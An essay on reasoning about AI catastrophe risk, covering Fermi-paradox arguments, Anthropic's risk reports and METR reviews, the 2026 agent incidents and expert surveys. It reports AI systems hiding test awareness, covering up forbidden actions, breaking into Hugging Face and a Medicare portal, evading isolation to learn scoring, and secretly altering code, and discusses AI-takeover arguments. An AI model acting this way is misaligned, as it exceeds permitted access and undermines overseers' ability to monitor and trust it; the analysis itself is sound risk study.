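Suppose advanced life requires n "hard steps", each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes all of them in time t is then proportional to t^n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear on their planets, far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps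 and no planet stays habitable beyond 50 billion years.

Their explanation is that some civilisations expand quickly, take over everything they reach and stop new civilisations from arising there. This sets a deadline for civilisations to appear, so anyone who sees an empty universe must have appeared early.

Hanson and colleagues estimated each of the model's three unknowns from observations. The history of life on Earth suggests that n is between 3 and 12. They used the date when humanity appeared to estimate how often expanding civilisations begin. The empty sky is evidence of how fast they expand, because slow expanders would be visible as patches usually far larger than the full Moon, while fast expanders arrive so soon after their light that few observers see them coming. Hanson and colleagues concluded that these civilisations travel at more than half the speed of light, already control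 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and would meet our descendants in 200 million to 2 billion years.

So an empty sky does not rule out expansion somewhere, but it suggests that expansion is rare, since in this model an expanding civilisation arises in only about one galaxy in a million. The 1% figures in the table of hypotheses apply to expansion that is common in our neighbourhood.

The model also implies that discovering a quiet civilisation nearby would be bad news. For the Galaxy ever to have had even one other civilisation, quiet civilisations would have to outnumber expanding ones by about 10,000 to one. To expect one that is active now, the ratio would have to be more than 10 million to one, even if each quiet civilisation lasted a million years. Humanity's chance of expanding would then presumably be tiny.

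The argument depends on whether humanity is early. If flares or a lack of atmosphere make planets around small stars uninhabitable, humanity's apparent earliness is much less puzzling. Hanson and colleagues reply that such problems would rule out only life that developed much as ours did, and that life might also arise elsewhere, such as on ocean-covered worlds. They accept that their model is probably too simple. The model also does not distinguish a civilisation that expands from an AI that has replaced one, so if expanding civilisations fill half the universe, they could all be machines that killed their makers.

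### The self-indication assumption

One argument does draw a pessimistic conclusion about humanity's future from facts about the cosmos. It uses the self-indication assumption, which also came up in the debate about the anthropic shadow. Suppose a coin toss decides whether one person or ten people wake up in identical rooms. Someone who wakes in one of these rooms and accepts the assumption should think it ten times as likely that ten people woke up as that only one did.

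Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, applied this rule to q, the chance that a civilisation at humanity's stage goes on to expand between galaxies. Let γ be the rate at which such civilisations appear in unsettled space. The share of space that nobody has settled yet is e^(−kγq), where k depends on the speed of expansion and the age of the universe. The number of civilisations that find themselves in our position, at our date and in an unsettled region, is therefore proportional to

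γ × e^(−kγq)

Nobody knows γ even roughly, so Olson and Ord gave equal weight to every order of magnitude over an enormous range. This amounts to a prior proportional to 1/γ, which cancels the γ in front. Adding up over all values of γ then leaves 1/(kq), so the prior on q changes as follows:

P(q) → P(q)/q, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one

Suppose somebody thinks q, a civilisation's chance of expanding, is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.05. Dividing each weight of 0.5 by its q gives 1 and 10, which rescale to 9% and 91%. Her average estimate of q falls from 27.5% to about 9%. The lower q gains weight because civilisations like ours can then be numerous without their descendants filling all the space where others could arise.

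The pessimism comes from the self-indication assumption, and the empty sky adds almost nothing to it. Olson and Ord found that a survey that detects no expanding civilisations leaves the result for q unchanged. The expected result of a survey depends on γ multiplied by q, and finding nothing lowers only the estimate of γ. Without the self-indication assumption, one would ask only how likely our region was to remain unsettled. The two weights would then stay close to 50% each, because civilisations are so rare over most of the range of γ that nobody would have arrived either way.

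The assumption is controversial. In Bostrom's best-known objection, a philosopher hears that physicists are about to test two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. He tells them not to bother because, under the assumption, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Most people think he should wait for the experiment.

Olson and Ord suggest that their use of the assumption is testable, because the assumption also divides the prior on the maximum practical speed of expansion, v, by v³. Someone who was undecided between 10% and 90% of the speed of light should become 99.9% sure of the lower figure. If very fast spacecraft turn out to be practical, something is wrong with the reasoning, and the pessimism about q loses its support too.

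If a civilisation must pass several independent tests before it expands, such as surviving and then choosing to expand, the division applies to the chance of passing each one. Olson and Ord conclude that every independent risk that could stop a civilisation from expanding becomes more probable. If humanity did begin to expand, that would restore the original prior, but too late to be useful.

However, q measures expansion, and a hostile AI could expand too. A civilisation whose AI killed everyone and then settled a thousand galaxies counts as a success in this calculation. Suppose we give two views equal weight. On the first, hostile AI usually takes over and spreads, so q is 0.9. On the second, civilisations usually destroy themselves in nuclear wars before they can build such an AI, so q is 0.1. Dividing by q changes the weights to 10% for the first view and 90% for the second. For anyone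 who expects a dangerous AI to spread through space, the argument is a reason to worry less about AI and more about disasters that leave nothing behind that could expand.

### Opposite conclusions from the same sky

The astronomer Michael Garrett has made the best-known case for AI as the filter. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he argues that AI develops much faster than space travel, on Earth and probably everywhere else. Civilisations therefore develop superintelligence while they still live on one planet, where a single disaster can destroy them. The disaster might be a war fought with AI weapons, or a virus released by a superintelligence that does not need its makers.

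Garrett estimates that civilisations last only 100 to 200 years once they can communicate across space. With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, the number of such civilisations in the Galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times that lifetime in years, or one or two. Astronomers listening for radio signals would probably miss so few.

But the same values imply that a new civilisation appears every hundred years. Crawford points out that such rates add up over the Galaxy's history, and at Garrett's rate about 100 million civilisations would have arisen in 10 billion years. If even one in a million of them had produced something that spread, there would have been 100 waves of expansion. As Sandberg and colleagues say of all such explanations, a filter that stopped only 99% of civilisations would do little to explain the silence.

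Garrett also accepts that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to spreading through the Galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that the activities of those machines should then be visible. Garrett's proposal works only if the AI nearly always either is destroyed along with its makers or fails to spread. A war might destroy both, but it is not obvious why a superintelligence that had deliberately wiped out its makers would not survive afterwards.

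Two posts on the discussion site LessWrong draw opposite conclusions from the empty sky. The first, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, argues that a hostile AI would keep growing until its effects were visible from other galaxies. Humanity is probably not special, so this should have happened many times, but nobody sees it. Something must therefore stop growth before it becomes visible. The post concludes that people should worry about this unknown limit, which may well be self-destruction, rather than about an AI that consumes everything.

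In the comments, one reader objected that we also see no sign of civilisations that survived AI, so one could argue by the same reasoning that AI destroys them all. The reader thought both arguments were unsound and concluded instead that other star systems are less like ours than people had assumed. Another reader pointed out that the best catalogue of individual stars covers only about 1% of the Milky Way, and that astronomers have checked few of those stars for Dyson spheres.

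The second post, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, argues that the empty sky is evidence that a powerful AI takes control. It reasons that large-scale space industry needs a great deal of computing, so AI comes first. Biological creatures would never all agree to stay at home, so something must keep them there. An AI could kill, persuade or coerce them, and coercion is the most likely, according to the post. It recommends that safety researchers stop counting on a future in which AI leaves humans free, and instead try to make AI's eventual control humane.

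A commenter replied that we see no large AI civilisations in the sky either, and that whether AI dominates its makers is a separate question from whether it expands. The author answered that if AI had no power over its makers, we would have to explain why both the makers and the machines stayed small. That is a fair point if civilisations are common. But the author dismisses the possibility that humanity is first as too narrow to be the default, and Sandberg and colleagues' work gives a good reason to take it seriously.

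In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, the Earth scientist Walton starts from a possibility that both posts play down. He finds it contrived to suppose that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers but then never expand. Even if most AI systems stayed at home, the ones that copied themselves would spread, and signal delays across space would make it hard to keep distant copies from changing. He concludes that humanity is probably the first in the Galaxy to get this far, and that its fate is still undecided. One reader suggested that space might be too hostile even for machines. Walton answered that an AI unable to colonise space would no longer frighten him, though such an AI could still kill everyone on Earth.

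### Suspicion of special positions

Many people distrust any claim that humanity is first, or that the present is a turning point, because so few people could ever truthfully make it. This distrust is easy to overstate when the claim is about being first. Being first is surprising only if many other civilisations come later, and if none ever arises within reach, humanity is first by default.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar argument about time in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). If humanity has a long future, an enormous number of people will live in it, so any one generation has only a tiny prior chance of being the most influential. If history will contain 10,000 centuries, a flat prior gives this century a 0.01% chance. Only very strong evidence that our time is special could overcome that prior. MacAskill also argues that people's ability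 to shape the long-term future has generally grown with their knowledge, so later generations will probably be better able to shape it than we are.

Toby Ord replied that a flat prior over all of time is the wrong choice. A period could be uniquely influential because of an event that can happen only once, such as extinction, and such an event is more likely to come early in a long history than at any particular later date. After 2,000 centuries of human existence without such an event, Laplace's rule gives about a 0.05% chance of one in the next century. If we count only the 100 or so centuries since farming began, the chance is about 1%. Both priors are low, but unlike a flat prior, they don't shrink as the imagined future gets longer.

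In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2023) criticised both of MacAskill's arguments and found important ambiguities in what he means by "influential". Uncertainty about how long history will last also complicates the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that history ends roughly now, after about 2,000 centuries, and a 90% chance that it lasts for 10 million centuries. The prior that this century is special is then about one in 20,000, which is the average of the chances in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. Using the average length of history, about 9 million centuries, would wrongly give one in 9 million. Nearly all of the one-in-20,000 chance comes from the case where history is short, so a person's prior that this century is special depends on how likely they already think it is that humanity will soon die out.

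Ordinary evidence can also overcome a very low prior. By MacAskill's reasoning, any given person is very unlikely to live in the century when machines first hold conversations, yet people alive today can be sure that they do. *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* objects that MacAskill gives no figures for his prior or his posterior, which makes it hard to tell how much evidence would change his mind.

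Influence is different from danger. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of MacAskill's argument explains that he measures influence by how much good people can expect to do by spending money now rather than investing it for later. A century could be very dangerous without being influential in this sense if nobody alive at the time could do much to reduce the danger. Someone could therefore accept MacAskill's conclusion and still give AI a 20% chance of ending civilisation.

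## The record of AI systems so far

The history of other inventions and the lack of any sign of alien civilizations are indirect evidence about AI. The direct evidence is what AI systems have done since people began using them widely, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Four years later, no AI system has caused a catastrophe, and some people think this suggests the danger was exaggerated.

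Four years is a short record. Counting conversations instead of years gives a much larger number, but safe uses are reassuring only if they are numerous compared with the uses still to come. Suppose people have held a trillion conversations with AI systems without a catastrophe. The rule of three then puts the upper limit on the risk at about three in a trillion per conversation. If people hold another trillion conversations next year, a risk at that limit would mean about three catastrophes that year.

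### An argument from non-occurrence

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, made a more careful argument from what had not happened. He examined the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both from the same year. Both build on the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. If such a machine's goals conflicted with human survival, people could not stop it.

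El Louadi wrote that nobody had observed any of the three things the story of AI catastrophe requires: sustained recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building better AI), autonomous strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that resists correction. He argued that their absence after sixty years should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe.

The absence of an intelligence explosion is evidence, but its strength depends on how probable that absence was if Good was right. Good's argument begins with a machine that designs machines better than people do, and no such machine existed in those sixty years. *AI 2027* put superhuman AI about two years after El Louadi wrote. People who accepted either work therefore expected no intelligence explosion by November 2025, so for them the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

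The record also changed in 2026. The main source on AI self-improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be as low as 1.3 times or as high as three. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research.

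This is a feedback loop like the one Good described, but people are still part of it. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers rather than doing research on its own, so nobody has yet observed self-improvement in El Louadi's strict sense. There is evidence against his claim that progress showed no sudden change of pace. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company's test scores began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025, about a month before El Louadi finished his paper. Outsiders could not have known this at the time.

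El Louadi also argued that progress was becoming more expensive. Yearly gains on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose almost fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as models approach that limit. METR found that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain Anthropic's acceleration.

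The evidence on strategic awareness is mixed. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic released to selected users in April. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, the model considered that it might be in a test but did not write this down. Earlier versions had tried to cover up forbidden actions and delete the traces. A system that does these things has some awareness of its situation, but nobody has shown that any model pursues a long-term plan of its own.

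Nobody has observed lethal misalignment that people could not correct. Such misalignment would itself be the catastrophe, or close to it, so citing its absence as further evidence alongside the absence of a catastrophe counts the same fact twice.

El Louadi anticipated the objection that AI becomes dangerous only past a threshold. He answered that AI improves smoothly as developers add computing power, across more than six orders of magnitude. But a system that improves smoothly can still cross a threshold and become able to do something dangerous that it couldn't do before.

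### How a developer uses its track record

Anthropic uses the behaviour of its earlier models as a formal part of its safety case. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, might be consistently pursuing dangerous goals and hiding them. The report made three main claims: Anthropic's usual training methods were unlikely to produce such a model, its tests had found no sign of such goals, and the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.

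Anthropic made the claim about training methods under the heading "Prior expectations", and supported it first with experience of earlier models. Many people had used Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessors, sometimes for important work. If any of these models had been pursuing dangerous goals, Anthropic would probably have seen warning signs, and it had seen none. Opus 4.6 closely resembled Opus 4.5 in training and ability, so it probably had no such goals either. Anthropic added that its training tasks were too narrow to reward models for seeking power. It also reported that its researchers had tried to create misaligned models and had found it hard to produce ones whose bad behaviour was consistent or subtle.

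The argument works like any other use of Bayes' rule, with the posterior from one model helping to set the prior for the next. Its strength depends on how likely the company was to notice a problem. Suppose somebody starts with a 10% probability that a company's methods produce models with dangerous goals, and the company then reports no warning signs:

| Chance of noticing warning signs if the goals were dangerous | Likelihood ratio of noticing none | Probability afterwards |
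|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |

Anthropic warned that this argument could not show that all its future models would be safe. The argument requires an earlier model that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and monitoring good enough to make the lack of warning signs meaningful. Anthropic also conceded that a model might decide it must never get caught, and so behave well for months after its release. Such a model would fall near the bottom row of the table. Anthropic thought this was very unlikely to happen without earlier, clumsier failures that revealed the problem.

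### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic had tried out this kind of report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. The February report reached almost the same conclusion about Opus 4.6.

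METR reviewed both and broadly agreed, with reservations. In its review of the pilot, METR thought that Opus 4 could be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with previous models. In March, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already used the model for weeks without major incidents. METR and the company therefore both relied partly on the absence of major incidents, so METR's agreement is weaker confirmation than an independent judgement would be.

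The conditions Anthropic set for its argument soon became harder to meet. Mythos Preview, which followed in April, was far more capable than Opus 4.6, so the record of earlier models was a less reliable guide to it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) still listed experience with prior models among its "background expectations". The company called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, yet judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A more capable model can do more harm when it fails, and people give it harder work with less supervision.

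In its August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* examines the report claim by claim. The company's individual claims still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

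People can reasonably raise a risk estimate just because they are less sure of the argument behind it. Suppose a company's argument implies a risk of 0.1%, and the risk would be 5% if the argument were wrong. If the company is certain of the argument, its estimate is 0.1%, but if it is only 90% sure, its estimate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. When an estimate is very low, most of the risk can come from the chance that the reasoning is wrong.

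METR's sharpest criticism concerned the danger that AI would speed up AI research too much for people to keep control. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was very low. The company had set itself an early warning threshold of making two years' progress in one with AI's help. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report called it plausible that the company had already exceeded that factor, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

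In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold Anthropic had named in advance. Even with full access to its own data, Anthropic could not say with confidence whether they had.

### A record of weaker systems

The main objection to taking reassurance from AI's record is that the record comes from weaker systems than the ones people fear. As with the software Littlewood and Strigini discussed, the record is evidence about new systems only to the extent that they resemble old ones, so the faster AI improves, the sooner its record goes out of date.

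One measure of the pace of AI progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that early in 2026 the best measured model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster had guessed 24 hours but soon decided that this was too low. On November 20, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

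At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. So a year without a catastrophe was mostly a year of using systems that could complete only much shorter tasks than current systems can. The public record lags even further behind current capabilities, because developers use some of their strongest models internally and never release them. In August, Anthropic disclosed one such model, which was somewhat more capable than the best it had released.

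Defenders of the record can reply that AI does not become dangerous suddenly. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, safe experience with one is good evidence about the next, and developers can advance by small steps. This defence is reasonable, and essentially Anthropic's, but it requires enough time at each step for problems to appear. Faster research leaves less time, which is Rodriguez's main worry about METR's findings.

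METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders must largely trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions. In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he says AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

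### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

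The news led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a faulty test setup had given the models internet access, and that the company had deliberately removed their cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

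In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that the government did not hear of it until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

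These near misses may be the early steps of a catastrophe, or they may show that people are catching failures while they are still small. Some incidents were likely in 2026 on either view, so the mere fact that agents misbehaved does little to favour one over the other. The details are more informative, because some of them fit one view better than the other. The percentages here are illustrative:

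| What happened | Chance if failures are growing towards catastrophe | Chance if people are catching failures while small | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents broke into outside systems | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| A developer found its own incidents only after a rival's | 60% | 25% | 2.4 |
| Agents sought only to do well in their tests | 50% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Nobody suffered harm on a large scale | 80% | 95% | 0.84 |

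If the four facts are independent on each view, the combined likelihood ratio is about 1.5 in favour of growing danger. Ben's 20% would rise to about 27%, and Ana's 0.1% to 0.15%. This increase depends on the late discovery. Someone who thinks late discovery was equally likely on both views would replace its ratio of 2.4 with 1, and the combined ratio would fall to about 0.6. Ben's 20% would then fall to about 13%. Whether the incidents should raise or lower his estimate therefore depends on how well he thinks developers ought to monitor their systems.

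The late discovery deserves some weight because Anthropic's safety case relied on the claim that it would probably notice warning signs. Mowshowitz points out that the company missed these signs until events at OpenAI led it to look. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, has since asked whether Anthropic can confirm that there were only three incidents. If there were only three, the rate was about one in 47,000 runs, and a company that ran a million similar tests under similar conditions would expect about 21.

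It is harder to judge how reassuring the agents' narrow aims are. Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but said the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it believed it was in a simulation, but that belief doesn't seem to fully explain its attacks. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked them, while acknowledging that it was more likely to do real harm.

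Mowshowitz instead argues that Anthropic's analysis concentrates on models that intend harm, whereas the harm at OpenAI was mostly a side effect of agents pursuing narrow aims. A record without catastrophes may be good evidence that models have no hidden plan to harm people, but not that they will avoid harming people while pursuing an ordinary goal.

Researchers have also provoked failures on purpose. In one set of simulations, Anthropic found AI agents that secretly changed code and helped users commit fraud. It called these cases early warning signs rather than real incidents. They show that such failures are possible. But researchers who look for situations that produce bad behaviour will find some whichever view is right, so the cases are weak evidence of how often it occurs elsewhere.

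### Warnings that came too early

People have also raised alarms about AI models that turned out to be fairly harmless. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text, but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and sceptics often cite the episode when a developer calls a new model dangerous.

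However, OpenAI had feared misuse, not the end of civilisation, and it had presented the delay as a precaution. A precaution against something unlikely will usually turn out to have been unnecessary. Suppose somebody warns before each of five new models that it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Even if she is right about the risk, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will cause one. If she had said 90% each time and been right, that chance would have been one in 100,000. Five models without a disaster should therefore hardly damage her reputation if she said 10%, but should ruin it if she said 90%.

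In reply to people who treat such false alarms as proof of safety, the writer Scott Alexander imagines a doctor whose patient wants to take an untested drug. The doctor warns that the dose may be dangerous, but the patient takes it and is fine. The patient then takes larger and larger doses, ignoring a new warning each time, until one kills him. Although the doctor's earlier warnings were all false alarms, the safe doses did not show that a larger one would be safe.

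The example is a good answer to people who think the failed warnings settle the matter. It is less useful for judging how dangerous the next model is, because readers already know that most drugs become lethal at some dose, whereas whether AI becomes catastrophic at some level of capability is part of what people disagree about. The doctor should also learn something from each safe dose, at least about slightly larger doses.

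Experts worried too soon about GPT-2, but forecasters who followed the field closely have also underestimated how fast models would improve. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

### Alarm that people could foresee

Some people say they will start to worry once AI systems do something really alarming. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this attitude in *Predictable Updating about AI Risk* (2023). He had taken the danger seriously for years and had expected systems like the language models of that time, but they still made the danger feel more real to him. He argued that people who can foresee becoming more worried should ask why they aren't more worried already.

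His argument follows from the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. This limits the chance she can give to becoming alarmed in the future. If she gives catastrophe a 1% chance, she can give at most a 2% chance to her estimate ever reaching 50%. If she gave that a 10% chance, it would contribute five percentage points to the average, so her current estimate should already be at least 5%.

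Suppose someone in 2022 put the risk of AI catastrophe at 1%, but said she would raise it to 20% if, by 2026, AI agents had broken into another company's systems and AI was doing much of the work of improving AI. If she thought there was a 25% chance of this happening, her 1% was too low, because a 25% chance of a 20% risk already adds up to 5%. If she gave it only a 5% chance, and expected to rule out a catastrophe otherwise, her 1% was consistent. She could then move to 20% in 2026 without having reasoned badly in 2022, though she may have been wrong about how fast AI would advance.

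Mowshowitz goes further, writing that people who greatly changed their estimates after METR's report on Anthropic must have made a mistake earlier. That is true of those who could have foreseen the findings, and he argues that AI companies had been giving similar warnings for some time. But a large change does not by itself show a mistake, since people should change their minds when they learn something surprising.

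The same rule applies to people who are already worried. Suppose a man puts the risk at 20%, but is 90% sure that by 2030 he will have seen enough safe AI to lower his estimate to 5%. Even if he would be certain of catastrophe in the other 10% of cases, the average of his possible 2030 estimates would be only 14.5%, so he should lower his estimate now.

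## Forecasts and surveys of AI risk

Surveys are one way to check whether people have changed their estimates as AI has advanced. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the third survey, which 2,778 researchers took in October 2023.

Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of very high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. A journalist could truthfully quote either 5% or 16% as the researchers' estimate, but neither figure shows how widely their answers varied.

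### How wording changes the answers

Grace and colleagues put two other versions of the question to smaller groups. One asked about the next 100 years and produced a mean of 14.4%, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes as the survey's result. The other asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Its median was 10%, twice the original question's median, although it covers only some of the ways AI could lead to that outcome. Part of a risk can't be more probable than the whole, so the median was probably higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

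Wording has an even larger effect on forecasts of timing. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the fourth survey, gives two dates by which researchers thought full automation was as likely as not. The date was 2042 when full automation meant machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 when it meant being able to automate every occupation. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

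So wording can easily double an estimate of risk, but it can't explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, like the one in Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 project.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median on the original question had doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump this much when fairly few of them change their minds. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

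Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts contacted for that survey replied. Researchers who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply, which would make the estimates too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

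Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Many of them work on the problem because they already thought the risk was high. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the AI Impacts results, since someone can think catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about harms she considers almost certain.

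Some alarming results come from a broad definition of catastrophe. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the definition included losses above $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs a panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which includes 339 experts as well as members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for exceptional records in forecasting tournaments). In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research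 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This definition includes catastrophes well short of extinction but excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts.

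An earlier LEAP result shows how easily a survey can be misread. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. Someone who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would also have answered 23%. The institute corrected its wording after a reader complained, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

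### Estimates after the incidents of 2026

LEAP's spring forecasts of catastrophe predate the July attack on Hugging Face, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of those questions since. Insider.gr's Greek version of a September Bloomberg article still relied on the spring figures.

Expectations of AI's importance had already risen before July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters made in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring. They predicted AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. A large impact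 need not be a disaster, and about 70% of the superforecasters thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Without earlier answers to the same question, we can't tell from this poll whether researchers have become more worried. "Very plausible" also doesn't correspond to any particular probability.

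Several prominent researchers also commented publicly on AI risk in September. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not slow down together. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

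Such statements are hard to compare. In 2023, for example, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 22% chance of an AI takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46%. His 2026 statement has no number, so it doesn't show how much his view has changed. People who make such statements are also more likely than their colleagues to be alarmed, and journalists are more likely to report them.

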